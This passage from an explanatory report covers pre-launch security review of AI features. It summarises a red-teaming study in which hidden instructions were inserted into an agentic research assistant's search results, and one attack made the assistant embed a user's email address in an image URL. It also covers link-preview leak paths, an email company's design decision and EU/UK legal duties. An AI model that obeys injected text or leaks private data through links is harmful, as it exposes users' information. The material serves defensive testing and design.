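The testers should repeat this test in every version of the app, since OpenAI's Mac app lacked a check that its website had. They should also test links in answers and in drafts, answers that are still appearing on the screen, which SearchLeak exploited, and a second identical request, which Reprompt exploited. Once the test exists, software can run it before each release.

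Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to a whole product in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which searches documents and the web, then summarises, revises and finalises a report. They inserted hostile text directly into the search results instead of waiting for the assistant to find a malicious document. They measured the attack's effect at three stages of the work, which showed where the product weakened or stopped it.

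They wrote 22 scenarios, some with hidden instructions in the search results and others with harmful requests from the user. With 21 attacks per scenario and five runs of each, this gave

22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310 runs

The researchers scored each result from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success). The average score for hidden instructions fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report, so the later stages removed some of the attacker's material. The average for harmful requests from users rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios. In one example, the assistant put a test user's email address into an image URL in its report. Many of the thefts described earlier began this way.

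The researchers then told the assistant not to include unrelated links or text in its final report. This roughly halved the average score in the scenarios they retested, but each of those attacks still succeeded at least once. In a separate test of 2,200 harmful requests from users, stricter prompts and a small safety model cut the success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%.

The scores don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The researchers inserted text into the search results, which assumes that an attacker has already got it there. An AI judge did much of the scoring and agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76.8% of 99 sampled results. The assistant also followed a fixed sequence of steps with read-only search tools, so the study provides little evidence about agents that choose their own actions. The researchers didn't measure whether the instruction about links made the reports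 less useful.

Some companies now also automate the search for attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and error, to find attacks on the company's browser agent so that engineers can fix the weaknesses.

### Does reviewing features reduce incidents?

Neither Microsoft's account nor the NVIDIA study shows whether reviewing features before launch reduces incidents, because neither compares reviewed products with similar unreviewed ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe what their team found but don't estimate how many incidents it prevented. Ghosh and colleagues measured attacks in a test environment. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and researchers still found EchoLeak in Copilot seven years later, so having such a team doesn't guarantee that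 a product launches without vulnerabilities.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines recent red-teaming exercises and the research on them. It concludes that red teaming can be useful, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A seven-step review could easily become security theater too if a team fills in the table and launches the feature regardless.

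The case for this review is strongest where a test has a definite answer. Testers can check whether a server requests the address in a model's answer, or whether a sandbox accepts another customer's API key. These tests would probably have exposed the leaks in Anthropic's Slack connector and Claude's sandbox, though someone would have had to think of trying another customer's key, which is easier in hindsight. The review is less likely to predict how thousands of people will misuse a feature such as Grok's edit button.

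A company could collect some evidence of its own by recording which flaws each review found, which ones outsiders reported later, and whether those later flaws were on a path the team had traced. If outsiders kept finding flaws on paths marked as safe, the review would need to change. Introducing the review in some product teams before others and comparing their results would give better evidence, although serious incidents are probably too rare for a small company to learn much that way.

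### The decision

The email company decides to launch a smaller version of the feature. A user who types or pastes a link into a draft can press "Add preview" to get a card. Links the assistant writes in answers or drafts show only the site's name, which the app reads from the address without contacting any server. The model can't press the button or read the card, and the server blocks internal addresses.

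This removes the six automatic paths. A user could still copy a link from the assistant's answer into a draft and ask for a preview, which would send any data in the address to the site. The company accepts this because clicking the link would do the same. Users lose the cards in the assistant's answers, where they might have been useful. The company could add them later with a check like OpenAI's if it also found a way to handle short secrets.

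The head of the assistant team becomes the owner of the preview feature. The engineers who run the preview server know the feature better, but they may not hear when the assistant gets access to a new kind of private data. The owner can turn previews off from the company's servers without waiting for users to update their apps. The owner also receives outside reports about the feature, including those that describe only an entry point or an exit.

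Any of these changes would reopen the review:

- The model can read a card, request one or insert a link that the app treats as the user's.
- The assistant gets a new source of outside text or private data.
- The company releases the feature in another app or makes previews automatic.
- The preview server starts using another company's service to fetch pages.
- Someone reports a way around one of the restrictions.

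The company wouldn't need to repeat the whole review for a new model, because the restrictions don't depend on how well the model behaves. The company would still rerun its tests. Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to an agent's model, tools or code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after a team completes it.

### Legal duties before launch

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks, and at least once a year. According to the European Commission, they must also have an independent audit at least once a year.

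Smaller platforms don't have this duty, however risky their new features are. Whether a large platform reviews a feature before launch depends largely on whether it considers the feature critical, as X showed when it left Grok out of its risk reports. An audit may catch such an omission, but possibly only after launch.

Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* has a lower threshold. Before making any significant change to a service's design or operation, a provider must assess how the change would affect the risk of illegal content. The duty isn't limited to very large companies. It covers services where users can encounter one another's content, and the Act's section *Illegal content risk assessment duties* applies the same rule to search services. Ofcom's investigation of X is partly about whether the company met this duty.

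Providers get more time to assess a new service than a changed one. According to Ofcom's *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act*, a provider has three months after launching a service to complete the first risk assessment, so a risky feature included at launch could be in use before the provider has finished assessing it.

The British duty also concerns illegal content, which covers many of Grok's images much more clearly than a leak through a link preview. The definition of a user-to-user service in the *Online Safety Act 2023* excludes an assistant whose answers only its own user can see, as well as the standalone Grok service. Neither of these duties would have required the email company to test its previews before launch.
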